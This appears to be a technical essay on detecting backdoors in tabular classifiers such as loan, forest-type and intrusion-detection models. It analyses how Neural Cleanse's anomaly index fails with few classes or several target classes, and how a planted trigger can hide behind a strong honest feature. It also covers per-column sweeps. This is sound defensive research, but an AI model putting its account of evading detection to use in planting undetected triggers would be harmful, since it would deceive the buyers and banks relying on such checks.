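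A better decision rule can also allow for the number of classes. With more classes, the most extreme one will lie further out by chance alone. *CSO-LLM*, whose search gives each class a score that is higher for more suspicious classes, sets aside the highest score, μ, and fits a distribution to the rest. If G(μ) is the probability that an ordinary class scores no more than μ, then

p = 1 − G(μ)^(K − 1)

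is the probability that the highest of K − 1 ordinary classes would score above μ. The method reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05. A score two standard deviations above the centre of a normal distribution gives p = 0.19 when there are ten classes, so the method would not flag it. When a model has too few classes to fit a distribution, *CSO-LLM* compares the highest score with a fixed threshold instead.

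### Two or three classes

Qiu and colleagues' result that every two-class model, such as the bank's, has an index of 0.67 follows from the definition alone. Call the two mask norms a and b, with a smaller than b. Their median is (a + b)/2, and each norm lies (b − a)/2 away from it. Both distances are the same, so the MAD is also (b − a)/2, and the index of either class is

((b − a)/2) / (1.4826 × (b − a)/2) = 1/1.4826 = 0.6745.

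The norms cancel out. A model with norms of 1 and 1,000 gets the same index as a model with norms of 50 and 51. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold would flag either every two-class model or none. (If the norms are equal, the index is zero divided by zero.)

With three classes the index can vary, but it depends too much on a single gap. Let the norms be a, b and c in increasing order. The median is b, and the distances from it are b − a, 0 and c − b. The MAD is therefore the smaller of the two gaps. If the lower gap, b − a, is no larger than the upper one, the smallest mask has an index of 0.6745 again. Otherwise its index is

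0.6745 × (b − a)/(c − b).

With three classes, the smallest mask's anomaly index exceeds 2 only if the gap between the smallest and middle norms is at least about three times the gap between the middle and largest. Norms of 10, 50 and 70 give an index of 1.35, so the model passes even though its smallest mask is a fifth the size of the next. Norms of 58, 61 and 62 give 2.02, so Neural Cleanse would flag a mask that is only 5% smaller than the next.

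False alarms are also common with three classes. If a clean model's three norms were independent draws from one normal distribution, the threshold would flag the smallest as abnormal about 23% of the time. This is partly because the MAD tends to underestimate the spread when there are few values, a bias that Park and colleagues call serious. With three values, the MAD is about a third too low on average, even after multiplication by 1.4826.

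### Several target classes

An attacker can plant several backdoors in one model, each with its own trigger and target class. Their small masks then widen the spread against which Neural Cleanse judges each of them. The seven invented norms show how:

| Mask norms (target classes first) | Median | MAD | Index of the smallest mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2.1**, 5.8, 6.0, 6.4, 6.9, 7.3, 7.7 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
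| **2.1**, **2.4**, 6.0, 6.4, 6.9, 7.3, 7.7 | 6.4 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| **2.1**, **2.2**, **2.4**, 6.4, 6.9, 7.3, 7.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| **2.1**, **2.2**, **2.4**, **2.5**, 6.9, 7.3, 7.7 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

With four target classes, the median value belongs to a target class. The three clean classes now have the extreme values, but these are unusually large and Neural Cleanse flags only unusually small ones, so the model passes.

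Wang and colleagues assume that most classes have no backdoor, but in their experiments detection failed well before half of the classes were targets. Detection worked with up to 8 target classes out of 43 in the traffic sign model (19%), 3 out of 10 for handwritten digits (30%), 375 out of 1,283 in YouTube Face (29%) and 24 out of 65 in PubFig (37%).

The search still recovered the right trigger for every target class in the traffic sign model, and all of these triggers were smaller than those for the clean classes. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the recovered triggers by eye. This is harder with tabular data, where a trigger might be four plausible values in a loan application, than with photos, where it might be a white square in the corner.

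### A test that examines each class separately

Xiang and colleagues proposed a statistic that doesn't compare classes, so it can work when there are only two. They look for a small change that flips the model's answer on one input, then check whether it also flips the answer on other inputs of the same class. This should rarely happen in a clean model. It should happen often in a backdoored model, because the search should keep finding changes close to the planted trigger, which works on nearly all of those inputs.

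For a two-class model f and an input x, let v*(x) be the smallest change v for which f(x + v) differs from f(x). No search finds it exactly, so they accept any change that flips the answer and is at most ε larger than v*(x). The transferable set T(x) contains every input y of the same class that at least one of these changes also flips. The expected transferability of class i is

ET = E[P(Y ∈ T(X) | X)],

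where X and Y are independent random inputs from class i. In words, it is the probability that a change made for one random input also works on another. If it is above ½, Xiang and colleagues conclude that the other class is the target of a backdoor.

The threshold of ½ comes from counting pairs. For two random inputs, the changes may transfer in both directions, in only one, or in neither. Let P_both and P_neither be the probabilities that they transfer in both directions and in neither. A one-way transfer is equally likely to go from X to Y or from Y to X, so it contributes half of its probability to ET. This gives

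ET = P_both + ½(1 − P_both − P_neither) = ½ + ½(P_both − P_neither).

ET is therefore above ½ exactly when two-way transfer is more likely than no transfer. For example, if 10% of pairs transfer both ways, 20% transfer one way and 70% don't transfer at all, ET is 0.2.

For clean models, Xiang and colleagues rely on the general observation that a change usually has to be much larger to flip many inputs than to flip one. They checked this on 50 pairs of images from each of six clean models. For most pairs, the smallest change that flipped both images was larger than the smallest change for either image individually. A change that flips one image is therefore most likely not to transfer to the other, but this doesn't guarantee that ET stays below ½.

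For backdoored models, ET provably equals 1 if the planted trigger always works and its size is no more than ε, but this guarantee depends on a somewhat inexact search. Another theorem shows that P_both falls to zero as ε does, and its proof does not assume that the model is clean. A perfect search would therefore keep ET at or below ½, even on a backdoored model. Real searches are far from perfect, so this is more a theoretical gap than a practical problem, but it means that a better optimiser would not necessarily make a better detector.

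The procedure for one class is as follows:

1. Take a small set of clean images from the class, 20 in the main experiments.
2. For one image, search from a random starting point for a small change that flips the model's answer.
3. Apply the change to the other 19 images and record which of them flip.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until four searches in a row add no new image to the record.
5. Calculate the share of the 19 images on the record.
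6. Do the same for every image and average the shares. Report a backdoor if the average is above ½.

### How well expected transferability worked

Xiang and colleagues built two-class tasks from six image data sets, 45 from CIFAR-10 and 20 from each of the others. They ran the procedure with two searches, one for slight changes to pixel values and the other the mask-and-pattern search of Neural Cleanse. They tested each search on clean models and on models backdoored with the type of trigger it looks for. Many of the backdoored models had two backdoors, one for each class, and a detection counted only if the method found every target class.

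| Search | Backdoored models detected | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|
| Slight pixel changes | 136 of 145 | 145 of 145 |
| Mask and pattern | 103 of 105 | 131 of 145 |

A threshold of ½ on expected transferability worked for all the data sets and network types. Mask norms also separated target classes from other classes within a single data set, but the threshold differed between data sets. A defender with reference models for the same task could find the right threshold, so expected transferability is most useful to a defender without such models.

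It also needs little data. On the CIFAR-10 tasks with slight pixel changes, five images per class gave fairly good accuracy, and two per class were enough to catch about 80% of the backdoors with less than 10% false alarms.

For models with more classes, the method tests each class in turn and treats all the others as one class. Xiang and colleagues compared it with an earlier detector of their own on ten five-class tasks, using three clean images per class. The earlier detector looks for unusually small pixel changes, and they ran it both with its original decision rule and with the anomaly index at a threshold of 2.

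| Decision rule | One backdoor: detected | Two backdoors: detected | No backdoor: passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected transferability | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Original rule of the earlier detector | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Anomaly index | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The original rule assumes at most one backdoor, so it fails with two. The anomaly index does poorly even with one backdoor, as expected from the arithmetic for small numbers of classes. Thirty models are too few to show that expected transferability makes no mistakes, but the difference between the methods is large.

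Xiang and colleagues attribute the backdoors missed in the two-class tests mainly to searches that failed to recover the important parts of the trigger. All 14 false alarms in those tests came from the mask-and-pattern search. The researchers suspect that some classes have a natural feature that fits under a small mask and changes the model's answer on most images, but they did not test this.

If they are right, tables should be harder than images. Consider a clean loan model that approves applicants who earn at least 30,000 and refuses everyone else. An applicant who earns 20,000 needs 10,000 more, and one who earns 25,000 needs 5,000 more. Adding 10,000 gets both approved, but adding 5,000 gets only the second approved. For any two refused applicants with different incomes, the larger increase works for both and the smaller works for only one, so ET is ½, which is the threshold.

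A search that overwrites values gives a worse result. For any refused applicant, the smallest mask covers only the income column, and the new value is 30,000 or more. The same replacement gets every other refused applicant approved too, so all pairs transfer in both directions and ET is 1. The method therefore reports a backdoor in a model that has none.

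## Why one sensitive feature can look like a trigger

In the honest loan model with the 30,000 threshold, overwriting the income column behaves just like a trigger because it changes only one column and works on any row. Whether such a change exists for an honest model depends on how sensitive the model is to individual features, but "sensitive" can mean at least three things.

### Three meanings of sensitivity

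One meaning of sensitivity is the gradient, which measures how fast the model's score changes when a feature moves slightly from its current value. Because it describes only small changes around one row, it can understate or overstate the effect of larger ones. In the income model, the gradient is zero for an applicant who earns 20,000 because one more unit of income changes nothing, although 10,000 more would change the answer. A term such as 0.1·sin(100·x) has a gradient of up to 10, but it never moves the score by more than 0.2.

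In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use the word in a similar local sense, for functions whose output changes abruptly when the input changes slightly. They measure a model's complexity by drawing straight lines between pairs of training rows and adding up every rise and fall of the output along each line. An output that rises by 1 and falls by 1 ten times scores 20, even though it ends where it began. A high score therefore means many abrupt changes, which need not lead to any particular class.

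Sensitivity can also mean an importance score, which summarises how much a trained model uses a feature across a whole data set. *Tabdoor* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a revised version of their study of backdoors in tables, averaged the scores from five kinds of model trained on clean data. Such a score doesn't show which value of a feature would change the prediction, or in which direction. For example, if a model approves applicants whenever x₁·x₂ is positive, x₁ is essential to it, but setting x₁ to 2 in every row gets only the applicants with a positive x₂ approved. Conversely, a bankruptcy flag set in one row out of 1,000 may have a low average importance, yet setting it in every row could get everyone refused.

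Feature importance was also a poor guide to which features make good planted triggers. Pleiter and colleagues found that, at low poisoning rates, triggers in more important features worked better on the Higgs data and on a synthetic table. But on the loan data, two of the three transformer models often learned triggers in less important features more easily. Poisoning left the importance rankings mostly unchanged, so comparing rankings would not have revealed the backdoor.

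The third meaning is the effect of setting a feature to one value everywhere. Write x[j→v] for the row x with feature j set to v. The share of rows that the model then puts in class c is

S(j, v, c) = P[f(x[j→v]) = c].

If x is drawn from rows outside class c, this share is exactly the attack success rate of a one-feature trigger with target class c. A trigger's values are fixed in advance and have to work on rows that differ in everything else, which neither the gradient nor an importance score tests. A trigger search looks for features and values that bring this share close to 1, and it will find them whether or not anyone planted them. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) even defines a search as successful if it finds any change that sends enough inputs to the target class, whether or not the attacker chose that change.

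### A pixel and a credit grade

A single pixel carries little information about what a photo shows, so natural triggers in images tend to need many pixels. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a clean model trained on the photo collection ImageNet. A 625-pixel patch (25 × 25) resembling the eyes and beak of a junco made the model classify 78% of hummingbird photos as juncos. The patch works by adding a recognisable part of a junco to the photo.

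Liu, Shen and colleagues consider natural triggers inevitable. If someone replaces 80% of a photo with part of a photo from another class, the model will very likely answer with that other class. The more similar the two classes are, the smaller the replacement needs to be. In the second round of TrojAI, some classes of synthetic traffic sign differed only in a small symbol at the centre, and up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. Allowing larger triggers led to more false alarms. When ABS could use up to 3,200 pixels, the size of the largest planted triggers in that round, it raised false alarms on more than 400 of the clean models.

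A credit grade is informative by itself because it summarizes the lender's view of a loan's risk, condensing much of an applicant's history into one column. Pleiter and colleagues ranked grade, sub-grade and interest rate as the three most important features in the Lending Club data, and all three reflect the lender's view of the risk. Overwriting one of them is more like pasting in the junco's head than changing a pixel. Pleiter and colleagues warn that such influential features make it harder to reverse-engineer triggers.

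### A loan model with one strong feature

The following invented model shows how a backdoor can hide behind such a feature. Its features are standardised: for each one, the bank has subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, so a change of 1 is one standard deviation. The model calculates

score = 4·x₁ + small terms in the other features

and approves an applicant if the score is at least 0. Let x₁ be income, and suppose the refused applicants have scores between −6 and 0. Raising x₁ by 1.5 adds 4 × 1.5 = 6 to every score, which gets them all approved.

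Suppose the company has also planted a trigger that gets any applicant approved if x₂, x₃ and x₄ each go up by 1. The total change is 3, twice the change needed in income alone. A search for the smallest change that gets every refused applicant approved therefore returns the income change, so the bank doesn't find the backdoor even though the optimiser worked correctly.

More generally, let w be the weight of the honest feature, D the distance from the approval boundary to the furthest refused applicant, and |T| the size of the planted trigger. The honest change costs D/w, so the search prefers it whenever

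D/w < |T|.

With D = 6 and |T| = 3, this happens whenever w is greater than 2. If the weight of income were 1, the honest change would have size 6 and the search would return the planted trigger. The more the model relies on an honest feature, the more likely the search is to miss a backdoor with the same target class.

The result also depends on how the search measures size:

| Measure of size | Honest change | Planted trigger | Search returns |
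|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | 1.5 | 3 | honest change |
| Straight-line distance | 1.5 | 1.73 | honest change |
| Number of features changed | 1 | 3 | honest change |
| Largest single change | 1.5 | 1 | planted trigger |

The last row holds only if the absolute values of the weights in the small terms add up to less than 2. Otherwise, changing every feature by slightly less than 1 would also approve everyone. A mask that overwrites values behaves most like the third row. If the small terms never add up to less than −1, setting x₁ to 0.25 in every row of the data is enough to approve everyone, and this changes only one column instead of the planted trigger's three.

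Other researchers deliberately look for such changes in models without backdoors. A counterfactual explanation tells a refused applicant what would have to change for the model to approve the application. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) looks for explanations that cover a whole group, partly to check whether a model makes approval harder to reach for one group than for another. The paper points out that a single change that works for everybody must be large enough for the applicant furthest from the decision boundary. It therefore fixes only the direction of the change and lets the size vary from person to person.

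A trigger search must apply the same change to every applicant, but the change can fail for a few of them. Suppose 99% of the refused applicants in the invented model have scores above −4. A search that requires a 99% success rate then needs to raise x₁ by only 1. The planted trigger does not shrink in the same way, because it works only when all three of its parts are present. Lowering the required success rate therefore tends to favour ordinary features over the trigger.

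Ley and colleagues also proved that adding a fixed list of numbers to a one-hot feature, then rounding the result to a valid category, can only move rows from some categories into one particular category. A fixed shift to a categorical feature is therefore always a rule such as "if the applicant rents or has a mortgage, change their housing status to own", which is what a trigger in that column would do.

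The bank may well recognise income as a natural cause of the alarm. But it still can't clear the model, because the search returned only one trigger for approval and there may be another. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* says that trigger inversion can work poorly when one target class has several triggers. A sensitive legitimate feature creates that situation even when the attacker planted only one trigger.

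### A false alarm and a miss

With more than two classes, Neural Cleanse relies on the anomaly index. Sensitive features can distort it in two ways, as the earlier example with seven invented mask norms shows:

| Model | Mask norms | Median | MAD | Class to examine | Its index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no sensitive feature | **2.1**, 5.8, 6.0, 6.4, 6.9, 7.3, 7.7 | 6.4 | 0.6 | target class, 2.1 | 4.8 |
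| Clean, one class easy to reach | 3.9, 5.8, 6.0, 6.4, 6.9, 7.3, 7.7 | 6.4 | 0.6 | easy class, 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Backdoored, all classes easy to reach | 1.0, **1.1**, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.2 | target class, 1.1 | 0.67 |

In the clean model, one class is easier to reach than the others because of one feature. The mask for that class is nearly twice as large as the planted trigger's mask in the first row, but its anomaly index is still above 2, so Neural Cleanse raises a false alarm. Any mask norm below about 4.6, only 28% less than the median, would trigger the same alarm.

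The last model contains a backdoor, and its target class has a smaller mask than in the first model. Neural Cleanse misses it because every other class is just as easy to reach. The target class doesn't have the smallest mask, and the class that does has an index of only about 1. To be flagged, the target class would need a norm of about 0.7 or less. Fully overwriting a single column gives a norm of 1, so even a one-column trigger would go undetected unless the search overwrote the column only partly.

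Every class can be easy to reach if one feature largely determines the class and each class occupies its own range of that feature's values. Elevation separates forest types in roughly this way. Overwriting that one column with the right value is then enough to reach any target class, so the masks for all classes are about the same size.

*CatBack* may include real examples of such a miss, but only among its models with more than two classes. It adapted Neural Cleanse to tables, kept the method's original settings, and ran it on models with planted backdoors. Every anomaly index was below 2, and most were around 0.67, much as for clean models. Every two-class model has an index of 0.67, with or without a backdoor, so the two-class results can't show whether natural triggers from sensitive features hid the planted one.

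### Why accurate models depend on single columns

In many tables, a few columns hold most of the information, so a model that predicts well has to rely on them. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared neural networks with models built from decision trees on 45 data sets, then altered the data to find out what caused the differences in performance.

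In one experiment, Grinsztajn and colleagues removed features, starting with the least important. Boosted trees lost little accuracy even after half the features were gone. Trees trained only on the removed features had poor accuracy, so those features were mostly uninformative rather than duplicates of the ones that remained. In another experiment, the researchers applied random rotations to the data, which turn each column into a mixture of all the columns. Networks then outperformed trees, reversing the original ranking. The researchers conclude that the original columns matter because each tends to represent something meaningful by itself, such as age or weight.

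They also found that the relation between features and labels is often irregular. They blurred the training labels by replacing each with a weighted average of the labels of similar rows. Slight blurring clearly lowered the accuracy of tree-based models but hardly affected the networks, so the labels contained fine detail that the trees had learned and the networks had missed. With only the two most important features of a data set of electricity prices, a random forest learned narrow bands along the date column and reached 85% accuracy, while a simple network smoothed over them and reached 80%.

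The concentration of information in a few columns explains natural triggers better than irregularity does. The invented loan model is perfectly smooth and still has a natural trigger. Sharp boundaries let small changes flip some rows, but if the bands alternate, the same change sends some rows one way and others the opposite way, so irregularity alone does not create a natural trigger. It can, however, make the required change smaller where a sharp step separates one class from another.

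The choice of data sets also limits how far the results apply to tables in general. Grinsztajn and colleagues left out data sets on which a simple linear model did almost as well as more complex ones, which probably removed many smooth relations. *MultiTab* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2025) used a broader collection of 196 data sets and measured how much of the relation in each consists of rapid variation. By its thresholds, 43 were highly irregular and 38 were regular. Every type of model had difficulty with the irregular tables, and XGBoost, which has a reputation for handling them well, had one of the largest drops in performance.

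The ranking from 2022 is also out of date. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark with 51 data sets, found that recent deep-learning models perform about as well as boosted trees or better. The way networks caught up matters for trigger searches. Teney and colleagues let networks learn the shape of their activation functions, the curves each neuron applies to its input. This closed the gap with trees on 16 tabular data sets. The best version learned a separate curve for each column and produced sharp boundaries along individual columns, much as trees do. A simple function was still best for some of the data sets.

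A buyer therefore can't expect a better network to be less sensitive to single columns, and it may be more sensitive. But none of these studies set a column to one value in every row and counted the resulting predictions, so they give reasons to expect natural triggers to be common in tables without showing how common they are.

### Can anyone tell a planted feature from a natural one?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that the difficulty is more fundamental than a badly chosen measure of size. In their view, a trigger is just another feature of the data, and nobody can distinguish it from the existing features without assumptions about what the data should look like.

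They support this with two demonstrations on ImageNet. In the first, they pasted hats onto some of the cat photos in the training data without changing the labels. The photos were still plausible pictures of cats, but after training, adding a hat to another photo pushed the model towards "cat". In the second, they left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a photo made an ordinary model answer "tennis ball", which would count as a backdoor by most definitions.

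In the loan example, suppose that borrowers with a certain grade who asked for a certain amount really did repay their loans. Now suppose instead that those borrowers never existed and the company invented their rows. If the training data and training process are the same in both cases, the models are identical. Any test that examines only the model or its training data must then give the same result, however much computing power the defender has. By contrast, the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues rely on limits to what the defender can compute.

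Every defence therefore has to rely on some assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues list those behind existing defences. Some defences work only if poisoned examples look different from clean ones inside the network, and others only if the trigger has a certain shape or size. Neural Cleanse is in the second group because it requires the planted trigger to be much smaller than any ordinary input change with the same effect. That assumption fails for the invented loan model simply because income has a strong effect on its output.

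Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption: the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a given feature when exactly k training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more such example,

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

They defend the assumption that the planted trigger is the strongest feature by pointing out that a stronger feature would make a better trigger, and a defence would then have no basis for singling out the planted one. In seven of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, feature strength separated poisoned from clean training images almost perfectly. The eighth had so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference, but the method worked there too once they trained on smaller subsets. However, they trained 100,000 models for each attack and needed the poisoned training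 set, which the bank does not have.

Their defence of the assumption also doesn't fit the bank example well. A strong honest feature isn't necessarily a useful trigger. Applicants can't simply choose a high income or a good credit grade if the bank checks them, but they can choose the last digits of the amount they request. So the bank has a good reason to look for the planted trigger even when an honest feature affects the model more.

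The indistinguishability argument rules out only tests that work without outside knowledge, and the bank has such knowledge. It has real loan records that the company did not alter, and these can separate the two histories because they show whether borrowers with that grade and amount existed and repaid. The bank also knows what the columns mean and what effects to expect. More income should help, for example, while the last digits of an amount should not matter. The records help less if the attacker picks a combination that no real applicant has. They then contain no evidence that the combination predicts repayment, but a model without a backdoor may still happen to approve it.

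Something similar happened with the Higgs data, where Pleiter and colleagues tested an in-range trigger made of three common values. When they wrote these values into the test rows, models trained without any poisoning put nearly 90% of the rows in the target class. Poisoning raised this to almost 100%, but required altering up to 100 times as much data as an out-of-range trigger did. Even Spectral Signatures, which can examine the training rows, could not cleanly separate the poisoned rows from the others. If a search had recovered exactly the attacker's three values, it would also have found a natural trigger, and a perfectly repaired model would still put nearly 90% of rows with those values in the target class.

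## Sweeping each column of a table

The most direct way to find natural triggers in a table is to try every value of every column and count the predictions. An image has too many pixels and colours for this, but a table may have only a few dozen columns. Pleiter and colleagues used this method, which they call brute-force reverse engineering, on clean and backdoored TabNet models for the forest, loan and Higgs data.

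Each column sweep measures S(j, v, c), the share of rows that the model puts in class c when feature j is set to v in every row. It needs only the model's predictions, so it works even if the supplier keeps the weights secret. It also can't get stuck at a poor solution, as an optimiser can, because it tries every value on its list.

### How to run a sweep

1. Set aside test rows that played no part in training. Pleiter and colleagues kept 20% of each data set, which is about 116,000 rows of forest data and 118,000 loans.
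2. Choose a column and list the values to try, from the lowest in the data to slightly above the highest. For a categorical column, list the categories.
3. Write the first value into that column in every test row, and leave the other columns alone.
4. Run the model and record the share of rows it puts in each class.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other values, then plot one curve per class, with the column's value on the horizontal axis.
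6. Restore the column and move on to the next one.
7. If a clean model for the same task is available, sweep it too and compare the plots.

The curves include rows that belonged to the class from the start, so the normal size of each class matters. In the forest data, the attack's target class (class 4) makes up only 1.6% of the training rows, so a share near 100% means that almost every row has changed class. The two loan classes are equal in size. If a value puts 90% of all rows in one class, at most 50 percentage points can be rows that belong there. At least 40 must come from the other class, so at least 80% of that class's rows are misclassified.

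*tabular-backdoors* (bartpleiter, 2023) is the code repository for a master's thesis on these attacks. It has notebooks for preparing the three data sets, creating a backdoored model and running the defences on it.

### Elevation and slope

Elevation is one of the most important columns in the forest data. Pleiter and colleagues planted one backdoor triggered by an elevation of 4,057 and another triggered by a value in the slope column, which is less important.

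| Model | Column swept | What the sweep found |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Elevation | High values send rows to class 6 |
| Backdoored through elevation | Elevation | High values send rows to class 4, the target class; values near 500 send 100% of rows to class 5 |
| Clean, and backdoored through slope | Slope | No false alarms, and the planted trigger is visible |

In both elevation plots, one class takes over at high values. The plots differ in which class it is, but that helps only a defender who knows which one to expect. A forester might know which type of forest grows highest and notice that class 4 is wrong. Comparing the backdoored model with the clean one would also reveal this. Without either, the clean model looks as suspicious as the backdoored one.

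The response near 500 is a second problem, because nobody planted it. A defender who picked the strongest response in the backdoored model's plot could easily mistake class 5 for the target and then try to repair the wrong behaviour.

Pleiter and colleagues conclude from the slope results that a sweep can find a trigger in an unimportant column, provided the trigger uses only that column. This is true of the slope plot, but a defender doesn't know in advance to look at slope. A full scan of the same model also covers elevation, where a natural trigger for class 6 has probably survived.

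There is some evidence that it did. In the first version of their study, Pleiter and colleagues also ran Spectral Signatures on models with the slope trigger. In one run, a group of clean rows in class 6 stood out the way poisoned rows would. These rows had elevations above 3,639, and the researchers attribute the result partly to high elevation acting like a trigger for class 6.

A full scan of the slope model would therefore probably flag at least two columns as suspect, elevation and slope. The slope result would still be useful to the defender, because slope normally matters little and there is no obvious reason it should determine the forest type by itself.

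### Which values to include

The false alarm at 500 raises the question of whether the sweep should try such a value at all. Pleiter and colleagues set their out-of-range triggers 10% beyond the range of the data, using

trigger value = max + 0.1 × (max − min).

For a trigger value of 4,057, this gives

max = (4,057 + 0.1 × min) / 1.1.

One equation can't determine both the minimum and the maximum, but it narrows them down. The most common elevation in the data is 2,968, so the minimum can't be higher than that. If the minimum is between 0 and 2,968, the maximum is between about 3,690 and 3,960. For example, a range of 1,859 to 3,858 metres would put the trigger at 4,057.9, which matches 4,057 if the researchers dropped the decimals. The trigger would then be about 200 metres above the highest plot of land in the data, and a value of 500 would be more than 1,300 metres below the lowest.

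With that range, a defender who sweeps only real elevations avoids the alarm at 500 but also misses the planted trigger at 4,057. Widening the range brings back both the alarm and the trigger.

The sweep should include the values that the deployed system accepts, and it can safely ignore the rest. If the system rejects every elevation outside the range of the data, nobody can use a trigger at 4,057. If it accepts such values, the response at 500 is a real weakness even though nobody planted it. For the loan data, the out-of-range triggers used a grade of 8 and a sub-grade of 39, both past the end of their scales. A bank whose application system offers a fixed list of grades would never pass these values to the model.

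Numerical columns are harder to restrict. A new applicant may earn more than anyone in the bank's records, so a strict limit on income would turn away real customers. A range limit also would not prevent the false alarm on the clean forest model, because the model's response to high elevations probably begins within the real range. The clean rows that Spectral Signatures flagged as poisoned had real elevations.

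### Grade and sub-grade

In the loan data, Pleiter and colleagues planted a trigger in two columns, grade and sub-grade. Setting grade alone to its trigger value did not fully activate the backdoor, as one would expect if the model had learned to respond to the combination. A sweep of single columns can therefore miss a trigger that works nearly every time.

The same sweep raised a false alarm on the clean model. When sub-grade was set close to its trigger value, the clean model put more than 90% of rows in one class. A search for the smallest effective change would probably return this one-column change instead of the planted two-column trigger, as it did with income in the invented loan model. Pleiter and colleagues therefore consider larger triggers harder to find by reverse engineering.

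However, many of the rows behind the 90% figure describe impossible loans. Lending Club's sub-grades are finer steps within its grades, so changing the sub-grade in every row without changing the grade often makes the two contradict each other. The training data contained no such loans, so the model's predictions for them may be a poor guide to its predictions for real ones. A fairer sweep would change grade, sub-grade and interest rate together, using combinations that occur in the data. It might well find a natural trigger too, but nobody has reported such a test.

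Impossible rows can't fully explain natural triggers. The in-range Higgs trigger used only common values (0.877, 0.811 and 0.922), yet it sent nearly 90% of rows to the target class in unpoisoned models. Because the Higgs classes are almost equal in size, that share includes roughly 80% of the rows from the other class. A threshold would have to fall in the narrow gap between 90% and 100% to pass the clean model and flag the backdoored one.

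On clean models, out-of-range triggers that changed one column had a higher success rate than those that changed three, both on the loan data and, to a lesser extent, on the Higgs data. Pleiter and colleagues explain that a one-column change may leave the predictions as they were, so the model's ordinary mistakes count as successes. A larger change can push rows into the other class, which lowers the success rate. If they are right, the three-column change acted partly as a natural trigger for the class the attacker did not want.

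### Searching pairs and triples

To find a trigger that needs several columns at once, a defender has to sweep combinations. With d columns, g values per column and k columns changed together, the number of settings to test is

C(d, k) × gᵏ,

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k columns out of d. Each setting requires a prediction for every test row, but a sample of 1,000 rows is enough, because a share near 90% then has a standard error of only about one percentage point. The table applies this to the 68 columns of the loan data and assumes a speed of one million predictions per second.

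| Columns changed | Choices of columns | Settings, 10 values each | Time | Settings, 100 values each | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 680 | under 1 second | 6,800 | 7 seconds |
| 2 | 2,278 | 227,800 | 4 minutes | 22.8 million | 6.3 hours |
| 3 | 50,116 | 50.1 million | 14 hours | 50.1 billion | 1.6 years |

With 100 values per column, searching all pairs of columns takes 3,350 times as much work as searching single columns, and searching all triples takes 2,200 times as much work as searching pairs. A bank could therefore search all pairs overnight, but not all triples.

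Testing only ten values per column makes it practical to search triples of columns, but the trigger's values may fall between the ones tested. The in-range loan trigger includes an interest rate of 10.99%, and a coarse list of rates could easily skip the values the model responds to.

A better shortcut is to test the values an attacker is likely to choose. Pleiter and colleagues tried the minimum, maximum, mean, median and most common value of each column as in-range triggers. The minimum and maximum worked at the lowest poisoning rates, but they used the most common values in their main tests because they expected these to attract less attention. Testing the minimum, maximum and most common value in every triple of columns takes about 1.35 million settings, or 23 minutes at the same speed. These settings include the in-range triggers from their main tests, but an attacker who knows which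 values are tested can choose others.

Searching more combinations also produces more false alarms. The sub-grade column belongs to 67 pairs and 2,211 triples, and many of these will look like triggers because they contain a sub-grade that works by itself. A defender can remove most of these repeats by flagging a combination only if it works much better than any of its parts. This rule still flags the planted loan trigger, as long as neither column is enough alone. But it doesn't remove every natural trigger. The clean model that approves applicants whenever x₁·x₂ is positive will approve everyone if both features are set to 2, but not if only one is.

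### How far the experiment goes

Pleiter and colleagues conclude that reverse engineering can't easily be adapted to tables, though they expect it to work somewhat better when importance is spread more evenly over the columns. Their plots are good evidence that natural triggers occur in real tables, but much weaker evidence of how often, because they show a few cases the researchers selected as typical.

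The experiment gives no false-positive rate and has no fixed rule for deciding when a curve is suspicious. A rule that flagged every model in which one column can send 90% of rows to one class would flag the clean loan model and almost certainly the clean forest model too. That is a bad sign, but two models are too few to estimate a rate. All the sweeps used TabNet, and FT-Transformer and SAINT might respond differently to the same changes. Models of the same type can also differ, since the odd group of high-elevation rows appeared in only one run.

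Unlike a buyer, the researchers also knew the trigger, marked its value on each plot, and had a clean model for comparison. Even so, they found it hard to tell the two models apart without knowing the target class.

An applicant who pays for a secret trigger wants a loan, so a bank can focus on changes that lead to approval. This removes the false alarms for refusal but leaves those caused by natural triggers for approval, such as an excellent credit grade.

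### The same inspection in intrusion detection

Researchers in network security had used a similar method before. An intrusion detector classifies network connections as attacks or normal traffic, using a table of measurements such as duration and packet size. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in such detectors and inspected them with partial-dependence plots. For column i, such a plot shows

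PDPᵢ(w) = E[f(X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁, w, Xᵢ₊₁, …, Xₙ)],

where f is the model's score between 0 (normal) and 1 (attack). In practice, the analyst sets the column to w in every row and averages the scores.

This column sweep averages the model's scores instead of counting its final answers. The two methods can give different results. If a change lowers every score from 0.9 to 0.6, the average falls by 0.3, but a model with a cut-off of 0.5 still classifies every connection as an attack.

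The trigger used the time-to-live value (TTL), a number in each packet that prevents it from circulating forever. Packets in a normal connection usually all have the same TTL, so its standard deviation is zero. The two data sets each contain more than two million connections, and only 7 in one and 965 in the other were exceptions. When the attackers varied the TTL slightly within a connection, the backdoored models classified at least 99.8% of attacks as normal traffic.

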